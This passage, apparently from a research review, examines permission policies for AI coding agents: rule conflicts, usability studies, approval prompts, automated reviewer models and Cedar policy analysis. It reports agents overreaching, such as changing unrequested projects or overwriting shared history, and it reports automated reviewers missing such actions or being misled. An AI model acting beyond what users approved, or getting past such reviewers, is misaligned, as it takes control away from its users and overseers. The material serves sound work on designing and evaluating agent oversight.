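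Delegated access avoids both problems by permitting an action only if the agent and the user each have the right to do it. This is the intersection described earlier in the section, applied to the permissions of the two accounts. GitLab's *Security considerations* describes its flows as limiting access with a "composite identity", which combines the agent's account with the user's.

Delegated access helps only if every route uses it. If the agent runs on Ana's laptop and her login for the hosting service is saved there, a shell command can use that login to push to payroll. The agent then has all of Ana's access, whatever its own account permits.

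The check also applies to each request separately, so it doesn't control where information goes afterwards. An agent working for Ana could read a file in billing and copy a figure from it into docs, where Ben can see it. Ana and the agent both have permission for each step.

Shared configuration creates another gap. GitLab projects have a file of set-up commands for flows, and GitLab warns that changes to it affect more people than the person who commits them. If Ben can edit that file, a command he adds may run in a flow that Ana starts.

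## Can people predict what overlapping rules allow?

To know whether an agent can push to main, a developer may have to combine rules from several files in the right order. No published study seems to have measured how often people get this right with agent policies. The closest evidence comes from firewalls and from file permissions, where allow and deny rules also overlap.

### An experiment with file permissions

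Reeder and colleagues tested whether people set permissions more accurately when the more specific rule wins a conflict. In their earlier experiment, people had done better with a new display, the Expandable Grid, than with the standard Windows interface. But as Bauer (2009) explains in the slides *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*, the team had also changed how the system resolved conflicts, so that the newest rule won. Either change could have caused the improvement.

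The grid has a column for each person or group and a row for each file or folder. Each square's colour shows the access that results from all the rules together, green for allowed and red for denied. Clicking a square adds a rule.

The new experiment had 54 participants, 18 in each of three conditions:

- the grid with specificity, where the deny rule won if neither rule was narrower
- the same grid with the Windows method
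- the standard Windows interface with the Windows method

In Windows, a deny rule overrides an allow rule if both are set on the same file. Otherwise, a rule set on a file overrides a rule set on its folder.

The participants were students of science, engineering or mathematics who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant looking after a music department's file server, which had about 500 users and groups and about 500 files and folders. In ten minutes of training, they learned how to add a rule, change a group's membership and check someone's effective permissions. The experimenter told them that a combination of rules can give a different result from any single rule, but didn't explain how the system resolves conflicts.

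Each participant did twelve tasks, six of which contained a conflict between rules. Reeder and colleagues counted a task as correct only if the final permissions matched the goal and the participant had made no unnecessary changes. On the conflict tasks, accuracy was 70.4% when the grid resolved conflicts by specificity, 41.7% when the same grid used the Windows method, and 33.3% with the Windows interface. Switching from the Windows interface to the grid added 8.4 percentage points, and switching from the Windows method to specificity added another 28.7.

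| Task | Goal | Grid, specificity | Grid, Windows method | Windows interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | keep his access to some files when he joins a group that can't read them | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | end his access to the grades after a demotion | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | keep him out of a folder after he leaves a post | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria | give her the same access as her fellow instructors | 61% | 83% | 39% |
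| Jana | let her edit a file despite a group's deny rule | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | let him read a file despite a group's deny rule | 72% | 22% | 39% |

### Why Jana stayed locked out

Jana, a teaching assistant, complains that she can't edit a handout. One of her groups has access, but a rule denies it to the other, so both conflict-resolution methods initially deny her access.

When more specific rules take precedence, the participant clicks Jana's red square to create a rule that names her. That rule overrides both group rules, so the square turns green. Sixteen of the 18 participants solved the task.

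With the Windows method, the same click creates the same rule, but the group's deny rule still takes precedence and the square stays red. The participant has to change the group's rule or take Jana out of the group. Two of the 18 participants succeeded.

Eight of 18 participants succeeded with the Windows interface. Many of the others added a rule allowing Jana to edit the file, saw it in the list and assumed they had finished. Windows shows effective permissions only after three clicks. The grid showed at once that Jana still had no access, yet fewer people solved the task with it. Evidently, seeing the wrong result wasn't enough for most participants to work out which rule to change.

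*More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011), a later paper about the same experiment, reports that the method made a statistically significant difference in five of the six tasks. It concludes that even small changes to how a system combines rules can cause problems that no interface can correct.

### Why Kent kept his access

Kent's instructor demotes him from teaching assistant to student. The participant has to move him from the assistants' group to the students' group and make sure he has only the students' permissions. Kent's personal rules let him read and change the attendance file and the gradebook, but the students' group has rules that deny both.

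With the Windows method, the students' deny rules override Kent's personal rules, so moving him into the students group is enough to stop him from changing the grades. With specificity, his personal rules take precedence because they are narrower, so he can still change the grades unless the participant notices those rules and removes them. Half the participants using specificity got this right, compared with 88% and 78% in the two groups using the Windows method, although the grid displayed Kent's remaining access.

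Accuracy rates count all errors equally, but the consequences differ. Jana will complain again if she stays locked out, but Kent has no reason to tell anyone if he can still open the gradebook. Errors under deny precedence usually block too much, while errors under specificity can leave access open without anyone noticing.

The Windows method isn't always the safer one, though. In one task, Lance loses his post as head teaching assistant, and a rule denies him access to a folder of administrative files. Windows still lets him read the gradebook inside it, because a rule on the file itself allows one of his groups to read it. Nobody using the Windows interface completed this task correctly.

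If deny rules always won, as they do in Claude Code and Codex, Kent and Lance would lose access without further work. Charles and Adria would need someone to change or remove a deny rule. So would Jana and Pablo, unless someone took them out of the group that the rule covers. None of the three conditions used this method, so the experiment's overall figures don't measure how well people would do with it.

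### How much the experiment can show

The experiment shows that the conflict-resolution method changes how often people make mistakes, even when the display stays the same. It is weaker evidence that specificity is better overall, because the averages depend on the choice of tasks. About three-quarters of specificity's advantage over the Windows method in the grid comes from Jana and Pablo, the two tasks where neither method starts with the right answer. On the other four tasks, accuracy is about 65% with specificity and 54% with the Windows method.

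Reeder and colleagues balanced the tasks so that each method gave the right answer by default in two. They had no data on how often such situations occur in practice. An administrator who mostly removes access would meet more cases like Kent's than like Jana's.

The participants were also novices who had to work out the conflict-resolution method while doing the tasks, and people who already knew it might have done much better. The results are therefore most relevant to agent users who accept rules at a prompt and never read the documentation. On the other hand, each task took only a few minutes, and Reeder and colleagues point out that they couldn't recreate the difficulty of remembering why somebody wrote a rule weeks or months earlier.

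The rules in the experiment named people and files, so participants could at least be sure which file a rule covered. Many agent rules instead match the text of commands, and someone reading `Bash(git * main)` first has to work out which commands it matches. No condition used allow rules alone, so the experiment can't show whether an allow-list is easier to use than a layered policy.

### Mistakes without deny rules

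Linux file permissions provide a partial answer, because people misread them even though they have no deny rules. A Linux file can have a list of entries, each giving a person or group some combination of the rights to read, write and run the file. The system uses the first kind of entry that applies to a person, checking for the file's owner, then the person's name, then their groups, and finally everyone else. An entry that names someone but gives no rights therefore works like a deny rule, since the system never reaches later entries that would give them access.

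For a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Relating Declarative Semantics and Usability in Access Control*, Krishnan (2012) gave tasks with these lists to students who used Linux regularly but had never used the standard tools for the lists. Nineteen students used those tools, and another 19 used a program Krishnan had written that shows and sets the resulting access directly.

In five tasks, the students with the standard tools got 68 of 95 attempts right, and those with Krishnan's program got 87 of 95 right. The students with the standard tools did worst when they had to let a user called Harry write to a file he owned, and 4 of the 19 succeeded. The list had an entry for the file's owner and a separate entry with Harry's name, and neither allowed writing. Only the owner's entry applies to Harry, because he owns the file, so changing the entry with his name does nothing.

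Another task was to let a group of engineers write to a file. The list had a mask, a setting that limits the rights most entries can give. Raising the mask for the engineers would also let three other people and three other groups write to the file, unless the student lowered each of their entries. Sixteen of the 19 students gave the engineers access, but none did so without a side effect or an unnecessary entry. When Krishnan applied this stricter standard to all five tasks, correct attempts fell from 68 to 22. The standard is harsh, since an unnecessary entry may do no harm, but it catches changes that a person checking only the engineers' access would miss.

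The students also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 after each task. Krishnan found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy with either set of tools. Surveys that ask people how well they understand a system may therefore miss mistakes, since people who have made one may feel just as sure as those who haven't.

The study was small, and Krishnan had designed one of the two tools it compared. Still, it suggests that a policy without deny rules can be hard to read if some entries override others. No entry in an agent's allow-list overrides another, so the problem with Harry's entries can't arise.

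### What administrators struggle with

The students had a few minutes with a policy that nobody else was changing, whereas administrators work with one policy for years and often share it with colleagues. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at two universities and three non-profit organisations. For many of them, the biggest challenge was knowing what the current policy was.

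Eleven of the 13 had at least one colleague with similar powers to change the policy. A network administrator called Ralf in the paper had his colleagues report every change to him, and he described his own memory as the organisation's most complete documentation. Another, Fred, had about ten colleagues making changes, and users could edit permissions on their own files. He had stopped trying to follow the current state of the system and only checked that each request didn't conflict with the university's broad rules.

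None of the people who maintained the policies liked exceptions, and four tried to ban them. Ralf said exceptions were hard to manage and easy to forget. David, who managed the doors of another organisation, refused to put exceptions into the system. Instead, security guards kept a separate list of people they could let into particular rooms. This kept the main policy simple, but it did not show everyone who could get in.

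When reviewing access lists, two administrators, Beth and Sara, occasionally found people who shouldn't have been on them. They received the lists regularly but reviewed them only once or twice a year. One of the door systems couldn't list everyone able to enter a room. Its administrator instead got questions about one person at a time, usually because someone had just seen that person in the room and was unhappy about it.

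Bauer and colleagues also describe a real case like Kent's. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion. The employee responsible had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and the bank hadn't removed the access rights from his old job.

The interviews show which problems administrators notice, but not how often they misread a policy. Bauer and colleagues found the interviewees through existing contacts, included no commercial companies, and held eight of the 11 interviews with people who managed access to doors, not files. But the administrators' situation resembles that of a developer whose agent combines rules from an employer, a repository and months of saved approvals.

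*How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) cites anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much access when someone reports being denied access. Someone who responds to an agent's blocked command by adding a broad allow rule makes the same mistake.

### Errors in firewall rules

Researchers can count errors in the policies organisations use by studying their firewall rules. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, Wool (2009) checked 84 sets of rules, collected from corporate firewalls between 2003 and 2005, for 36 departures from accepted good practice, such as letting outsiders reach services that internet worms often attacked.

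He found that 42% of the firewalls let outside traffic reach Microsoft's file- and printer-sharing services, which had helped several worms spread. More than 60% had at least one rule allowing some source to reach any destination using any service. Firewalls with newer software had no fewer errors than those with older software.

More complicated sets of rules had more errors. For one of the two brands he studied, Wool calculated complexity $FC$ by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections on the firewall, then adding the number of computers, networks and groups that an administrator had defined. For the other, he used the length of the configuration file, less 50 lines of standard text. Across both brands, the number of different errors roughly followed

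$$\text{errors} \approx 8 \log_{10}(FC) - 10$$

By this formula, a firewall with a complexity of 100 has about six of the 36 errors, one with 1,000 has about 14, and one with 10,000 has about 22. Wool recommends several small firewalls instead of one large one.

One of the 36 errors closely matches a common layout for agent policies. Wool counted it when a firewall let outside traffic reach more than 2,000 TCP ports, the numbered channels through which programs receive connections. He writes that this usually happens because one rule permits all ports and a few earlier rules deny particular ones, and he considers the result almost as risky as leaving every port open. The UT Austin instructor's settings have the same structure, with one rule approving every shell command and about twenty denying particular ones.

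These figures have several weaknesses. The firewalls belonged to organisations that had bought software to audit them, and Wool acknowledges that the sample may lean towards complex and badly configured ones. Large networks also give administrators more opportunities for error, so the number of rules may not be the cause of the errors. Wool counted departures from good practice without knowing what each organisation intended, so an administrator could have understood a risky rule and wanted it anyway.

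The figures also don't show that allow-lists are better than layered policies. Wool's measure treats allow and deny rules the same, so a long allow-list would count as complex too. He didn't count hidden rules, which never take effect because an earlier rule already covers the same traffic. Hidden rules bear more directly on whether people can predict what a policy allows, because a reader who relies on a hidden deny rule believes the firewall blocks something it lets through.

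### What studies of agent users have measured

Research on agent permissions has mostly measured people's attitudes or observed their choices. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved and 24.3% said they partly did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

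Salerno and colleagues warn that people tend to overrate their own understanding, and Krishnan's results on confidence give another reason for caution. Salerno and colleagues also asked about the agent's behaviour in general, and a person could understand how an agent plans its work without knowing that a deny rule in one file overrides an allow rule in another.

In some of the interviews, developers described wrong predictions about permissions. One developer refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent later stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. The permissions had allowed this, but the developer hadn't expected it.

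One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents can do or access. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports on the factors that influence people's permission decisions, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is about whether rules that people write beforehand stop unwanted actions. Neither measures whether people can read a set of rules and say what an agent may do. No published study seems to compare how well people understand an allow-only policy and a layered one.

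### What carries over to agent policies

Jana's problem probably carries over to agents. In Claude Code and Codex, an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule, so a developer who tries this will fail as the participants did. The developer may find out sooner, though, because the harness blocks the agent's next attempt.

Kent's problem could arise in Gemini CLI, where the rule with the higher priority number wins. An old allow rule can outrank a new deny rule in the same tier, and the developer may notice only when the agent does something the new rule was meant to stop. Users of Claude Code and Codex are protected from this because deny rules take precedence over allow rules.

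The accuracy rates themselves shouldn't be applied to agents. A developer with ten rules for one project has an easier job than a student facing 500 people and 500 files, but shell patterns and special cases for particular commands make each rule harder to interpret. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

The case for allow-only policies therefore rests mainly on logic. Such policies would plausibly reduce mistakes, since many participants in the older studies went wrong when one rule overrode another. But an allow-list may need many more rules to permit the same work, and Wool's results suggest that longer policies also lead to errors. A short layered policy could be easier to read than a long allow-list.

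Researchers could test directly whether people can predict what overlapping rules allow by writing two policies that permit exactly the same calls, one with only allow rules and one with a broad allow rule and a few deny rules. Participants would say whether particular calls run, list what the agent can do, and predict the effect of adding or deleting a rule. Repeating the test with longer policies would show whether the allow-list loses its advantage as it grows. Asking participants how sure they are would show whether they notice their own mistakes.

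## Do rules written in advance protect users better than approving each action?

In August 2026, Ting Yan compared writing rules in advance with approving each action for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, and the people who wrote rules ended up less protected. Rules ought to have had an advantage, because people write them before the agent starts, when they have time to think. Someone who can't work out what a set of rules allows could approve each action instead.

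### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan analysed results from 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day, which covered an inbox, a trip to the airport and some travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the requests, which Yan calls overreach.

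The participants used one of three designs:

- **Approving every action.** These 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** For these 44 people, a model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant.
- **Rules in advance.** These 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

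| | Every action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the requested actions went ahead in all three groups, so the groups that blocked more overreach weren't just refusing everything.

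Rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but took time to write. The total saving of about 13 seconds was too small to be reliable, although it might grow over weeks of use.

### Most people chose to be asked

Participants wrote 140 rules, and 114 of them were ask rules. Of the 35 people, 16 chose "ask me first" for all four categories. Participants therefore still had to make most decisions during the day. They faced 245 attempts at overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their allow rules let 15 run, and their ask rules turned the other 199 into prompts. They approved 133 of those prompts, which accounts for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

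Let $n$ be the share of overreach that "never" rules block, $q$ the share that ask rules turn into prompts, and $p$ the share of those prompts that the person approves. The share blocked is then

$$B = n + q(1 - p) = 0.127 + 0.812 \times (1 - 0.668) \approx 0.40$$

People who approved every action said yes to 40.3% of the overreach. With that value for $p$ and the same rules, $B$ would be about 61%, almost the same as the 60% that those people blocked. The rules themselves did little harm. The difference came from the answers to the prompts, and it appeared for all seven actions:

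| Overreach action | Every action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
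| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The table gives the share of prompts that people approved, and selection probably explains some of the gap. A person who would never let an assistant read their messages could write a "never" rule and not see the prompt, which left more willing people to answer it. But selection can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the overall figure also counts everything the "never" rules blocked. Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but nobody has tested this.

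A layered policy made up mostly of ask rules protects users only as well as they answer its prompts, and so does a policy that has only allow rules and asks about everything else. An allow-list that refuses everything else doesn't depend on users' answers.

### What the experiment can't settle

The three designs differed in several ways, including when people made decisions and how much each decision covered. As Yan acknowledges, the experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. It also had nothing real at stake and covered a single scripted day. Yan hadn't planned the comparison of approval rates as a formal test.

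Yan also stopped assigning people to groups at random partway through and recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between rules and approving every action was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

The broad categories may have pushed people towards ask rules. "Spend money" covered both the ride the user wanted and the lounge pass nobody had requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right for both. This doesn't explain the choices about private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything the user wanted. Yet 23 of 35 people, who didn't know what the assistant would try, chose to be asked.

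The automated review in this experiment could only allow an action or pass it to the participant, and it passed all seven overreach actions to the participant. Participants had approved 371 of the 386 overreach actions that ran across the three groups. The experiment shows little about reviewers that can refuse an action themselves, as the ones in current coding agents do.

### How carefully people answer prompts

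Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer might approve nearly all of them too.

To test whether people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

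Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting their own files. Even so, the testers did poorly for people who knew they were being evaluated.

Developers also report approving actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing the risk may not be enough to make people careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful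 over time.

Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell what an approval prompt would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without its effect on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script.

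People also give lasting permission for data. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports a study in which about 200 people trained an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing their data. They could agree or refuse, either permanently or just once. At least one "always share" answer came from 95.1% of them, though a single such answer in 20 could be perfectly sensible. In five of the questions, the researchers deliberately had the assistant also ask for data it didn't need. Participants shared this data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, compared with about 38% when they recognised that it wasn't.

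Prompts also lead people to write broad rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a shell allow rule by hand. Many of these rules, such as `Bash(python:*)`, allow almost anything, because a Python command can do whatever the shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

### Letting a model answer instead

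In automated review, a second model decides whether to approve an action. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flags. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

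Codex has a similar reviewer for actions outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and a person approving by hand would have had to decide on all of them. The reviewer refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

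OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of real use, a higher share than Claude Code's users approved. But it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent did something harmful that the user hadn't wanted. Approval rates are therefore a poor measure of how good a reviewer is.

These reviewers miss some dangerous actions. In an early test, Anthropic's reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to, such as treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared history. Anthropic concedes that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression". Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not guarantee security and report that testers misled it.

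Users may not know that a model is approving calls for them. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but a model sometimes approved calls to it without telling them, including one that created an email draft. The only way they found to turn this off was to withdraw access to the tool.

### The case for asking

The main argument for prompts is that the right answer often depends on details of the action that nobody knows when writing a rule. Yan's results support this in part. The 34 people who were asked to approve each action let through about 94% of what the user had requested and 40% of what the user hadn't, so they were clearly telling the two apart. They also distinguished between kinds of unrequested action, approving 88% of the calls to the airport and 21% of the public posts. "Never" rules, by contrast, blocked 11 actions that the user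 had requested.

Some approvals of overreach may also have been good decisions. A traveller who sees $12 insurance offered may decide to buy it, even though nobody asked the assistant to find any. In 56 cases, participants with rules were asked to approve an overreach action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Yan's data don't show whether they reconsidered once they saw the details or just clicked through.

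Preferences about sharing data also depend on context. For travel tasks, participants in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving their calendar but only 17.8% of those involving their online files, which held passport scans and visas, so a single rule for travel would be wrong for one of them.

Approval prompts protect users only if people keep reading them. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, in plain language, whereas Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds a day. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual actions. Plans may need more correction, but the difference suggests that people still use their judgement when the question is infrequent and worth considering. Experienced users may be shifting their attention from approving actions to interrupting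 the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, they approve everything automatically in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

One response is to ask users less often and block some actions outright. In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's security testers recommend that an organisation's ban on touching critical files should hold even if a user approves the action. They treat manual approval as an "infrequently-used fallback" for cases nobody foresaw. They also want a person to approve each attempt by an agent to break out of its isolation, for instance by opening a new network connection, so that one approval doesn't cover later attempts.

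Better prompts could also help. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers narrower choices than "allow once" and "always allow". If an agent wants to search for pricing data, the user can permit searches in the current file or in its folder, and the system asks again only when the agent goes further. In a study with 16 people, participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted permanent access to a whole tool in the standard design. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. The study was small, the researchers were testing their own system, and how often people grant permissions doesn't show whether they chose the right ones.

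## Can software show what a policy allows?

In the file-permission experiment, the grid showed participants that Jana was still locked out, but most of them didn't work out which rule to change. Software can do some of that reasoning for the reader. Simple tools gather the rules in one place, and the strongest can prove a statement about every call a policy covers. The table compares these tools on the three tests of legibility.

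| Tool | Decision on one call | Everything the policy allows | Effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of rules and their sources | gathers the rules to check | no | no |
| Warnings about faulty rules | no | no | reveals some rules that do nothing |
| Trial decision | yes | no | only for the calls someone tries |
| Examples stored with a rule | only for the examples | no | only for the examples |
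| Display of effective permissions | yes | yes, if the display can list the calls | yes, by comparing before and after |
| Logical analysis | yes | answers specific questions about it | yes |

### Lists and warnings

Suppose a developer has the three git rules from earlier, which allow `git *`, deny `git push *` and allow `git push origin docs`. Claude Code's permissions dialog lists the rules without combining them, so the last one appears among the allow rules even though the deny rule overrides it.

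Claude Code warns at startup about unknown tool names, but according to Anthropic, the check skips any name that contains an underscore, as all MCP tool names do. A deny rule for `mcp__calendar__delete_all_event`, with the final "s" missing, therefore gets no warning and leaves the real tool unblocked.

### Trial decisions and stored examples

Codex lets authors store tests inside a rule. This rule forbids pushes:

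```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
```

The author lists example commands in two fields, `match` for those the rule should cover and `not_match` for those it shouldn't. OpenAI says that Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules. Suppose the author adds `git -C . push`, which names a folder before the operation, to `match`. The check fails because Codex compares words from the start and finds `-C` where the rule has `push`, so the author learns about the gap before relying on the rule.

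Each example tests one rule by itself, so it can't reveal that another rule overrides it. For that, Codex has a command that tests whole files of rules:

```shell
codex execpolicy check --pretty \
  --rules ~/.codex/rules/default.rules \
  -- git push origin docs
```

Codex prints the strictest decision and the rules that matched. With the three git rules, it would print `forbidden` and list all three, so the developer could see which rule to change. The output covers only the rules, not the sandbox or approval settings.

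A team could keep a list of commands with the decision it expects for each, and test the policy against that list after every edit. This would catch unwanted changes in those decisions, but not in decisions about commands missing from the list.

### Displays of effective permissions

A grid like the one Reeder and colleagues tested shows the combined result of all the rules. Their grid improved accuracy slightly. For an agent, the rows could be tools and the columns users. The calendar server would fit easily in such a grid.

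A tool that may only issue refunds under $500 is harder to show, because its square would be neither fully allowed nor fully denied. The display would have to include the condition, and the reader would have to interpret it. A shell would need a row for every possible command.

### How Cedar decides

Logical analysis doesn't need a list of calls. Cedar, an open-source authorisation language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), supports this kind of analysis. Suppose a developer gives an agent a dedicated tool for pushing code, with one argument for the branch and another for whether to force the push. Two Cedar rules could govern it:

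```
permit (principal, action == Action::"git_push", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"git_push", resource)
when { context.input.branch == "main" || context.input.force };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the operation, and the resource is the thing it acts on. `context.input` holds the tool's arguments, and `||` means "or". The rules allow every push except forced pushes and pushes to `main`.

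*Cedar* (2024), by Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, describes a policy language that allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Cedar is therefore default-deny, and one forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. The order of the rules makes no difference, because evaluating one rule can't affect another. The only outcomes are allow and deny, so Cedar has no equivalent of an ask rule.

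Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024, *How We Built Cedar*) wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that default-deny, forbid over permit and order independence all hold. The working version of Cedar is separate code, which they compare with the model on millions of random inputs. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21 more.

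If evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule. A forbid rule that refers to a misspelled attribute could therefore block nothing. Cedar's validator catches this kind of mistake in advance by comparing each rule with a schema, which lists the valid actions and attributes.

### From rules to a formula

Cedar has no general loops, and its rules have no side effects, so software can translate a whole policy into a logical formula. For a given call, let $p_i$ be true if permit rule $i$ matches and $d_j$ be true if forbid rule $j$ matches. Then

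$$\text{allowed} = (p_1 \lor \dots \lor p_m) \land \lnot (d_1 \lor \dots \lor d_n)$$

This is the earlier formula for deny precedence, written in logic instead of sets.

Suppose the developer wants to replace the two push rules with one that permits only unforced pushes to `docs`. The repository has two branches, `main` and `docs`, so the developer expects the change to make no difference. If $b$ is the branch and $f$ is true for a forced push, the old and new policies allow these calls:

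$$\text{old} = \lnot (b = \texttt{main} \lor f) \qquad \text{new} = (b = \texttt{docs}) \land \lnot f$$

An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. Here it looks for a branch and a force setting for which the two policies give different results. It could return an unforced push to a `release` branch, which the old policy allows and the new one denies. The repository has no such branch yet, but a push can create one.

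The solver can also check whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refused. Such a call would have to be an unforced push to `docs` that is also forced or aimed at `main`, which is impossible, so the change only removes permissions.

Suppose the developer keeps the two-rule version but changes the forbid rule to cover forced pushes and pushes to any branch except `docs`. The solver finds no call on which this policy and the single permit rule differ. This proves them equivalent for every possible branch name, which a finite list of test commands couldn't do. The developer can keep whichever version is easier to read. Researchers could use the same method to prepare equivalent policies for a study of how well people read them.

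Cutler and colleagues designed the translation so that the solver never finds two different policies equivalent and never reports a difference that couldn't occur. Groups make this difficult because, without further constraints, the solver might base its answer on team A belonging to team B while B belongs to A, a loop that Cedar doesn't permit. A general rule against such loops can make the solver time out, so the translation applies the rule only to the groups and other entities that the policy refers to. Cutler and colleagues proved this design correct on paper. AWS released analysis tools in June 2025, and *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes the tools' translator as verified in Lean.

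The analysis is fast enough to run after every edit. Cutler and colleagues used the policies of three example applications to compare rules that each cover a list of actions with separate rules for each action. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They also tried a faulty version, with an extra action that only the combined rules covered. Median times for the individual checks ranged from about 45 to 134 milliseconds. The applications were small, so these figures don't show how long the analysis would take for a large organisation's policy.

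Cedar gives up some flexibility to allow this analysis. Rego, another policy language, lets policy writers define their own ways of combining rules. Cutler and colleagues say a comparable analyser for Rego would be difficult to build because Rego builds on Datalog, and no program can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

### Cedar in Amazon's agent service

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, uses Cedar to control tool calls, a feature AWS fully released in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway checks each of the agent's calls to remote tools against the policy and refuses any call that no rule permits (AWS, *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*). AWS generates the Cedar schema from the gateway's list of MCP tools, so a rule with a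 misspelled tool name fails validation.

According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, AWS can also analyse a new rule together with all the existing ones. This analysis is on by default, and a rule that fails it doesn't take effect. AWS gives three examples of faults it can find:

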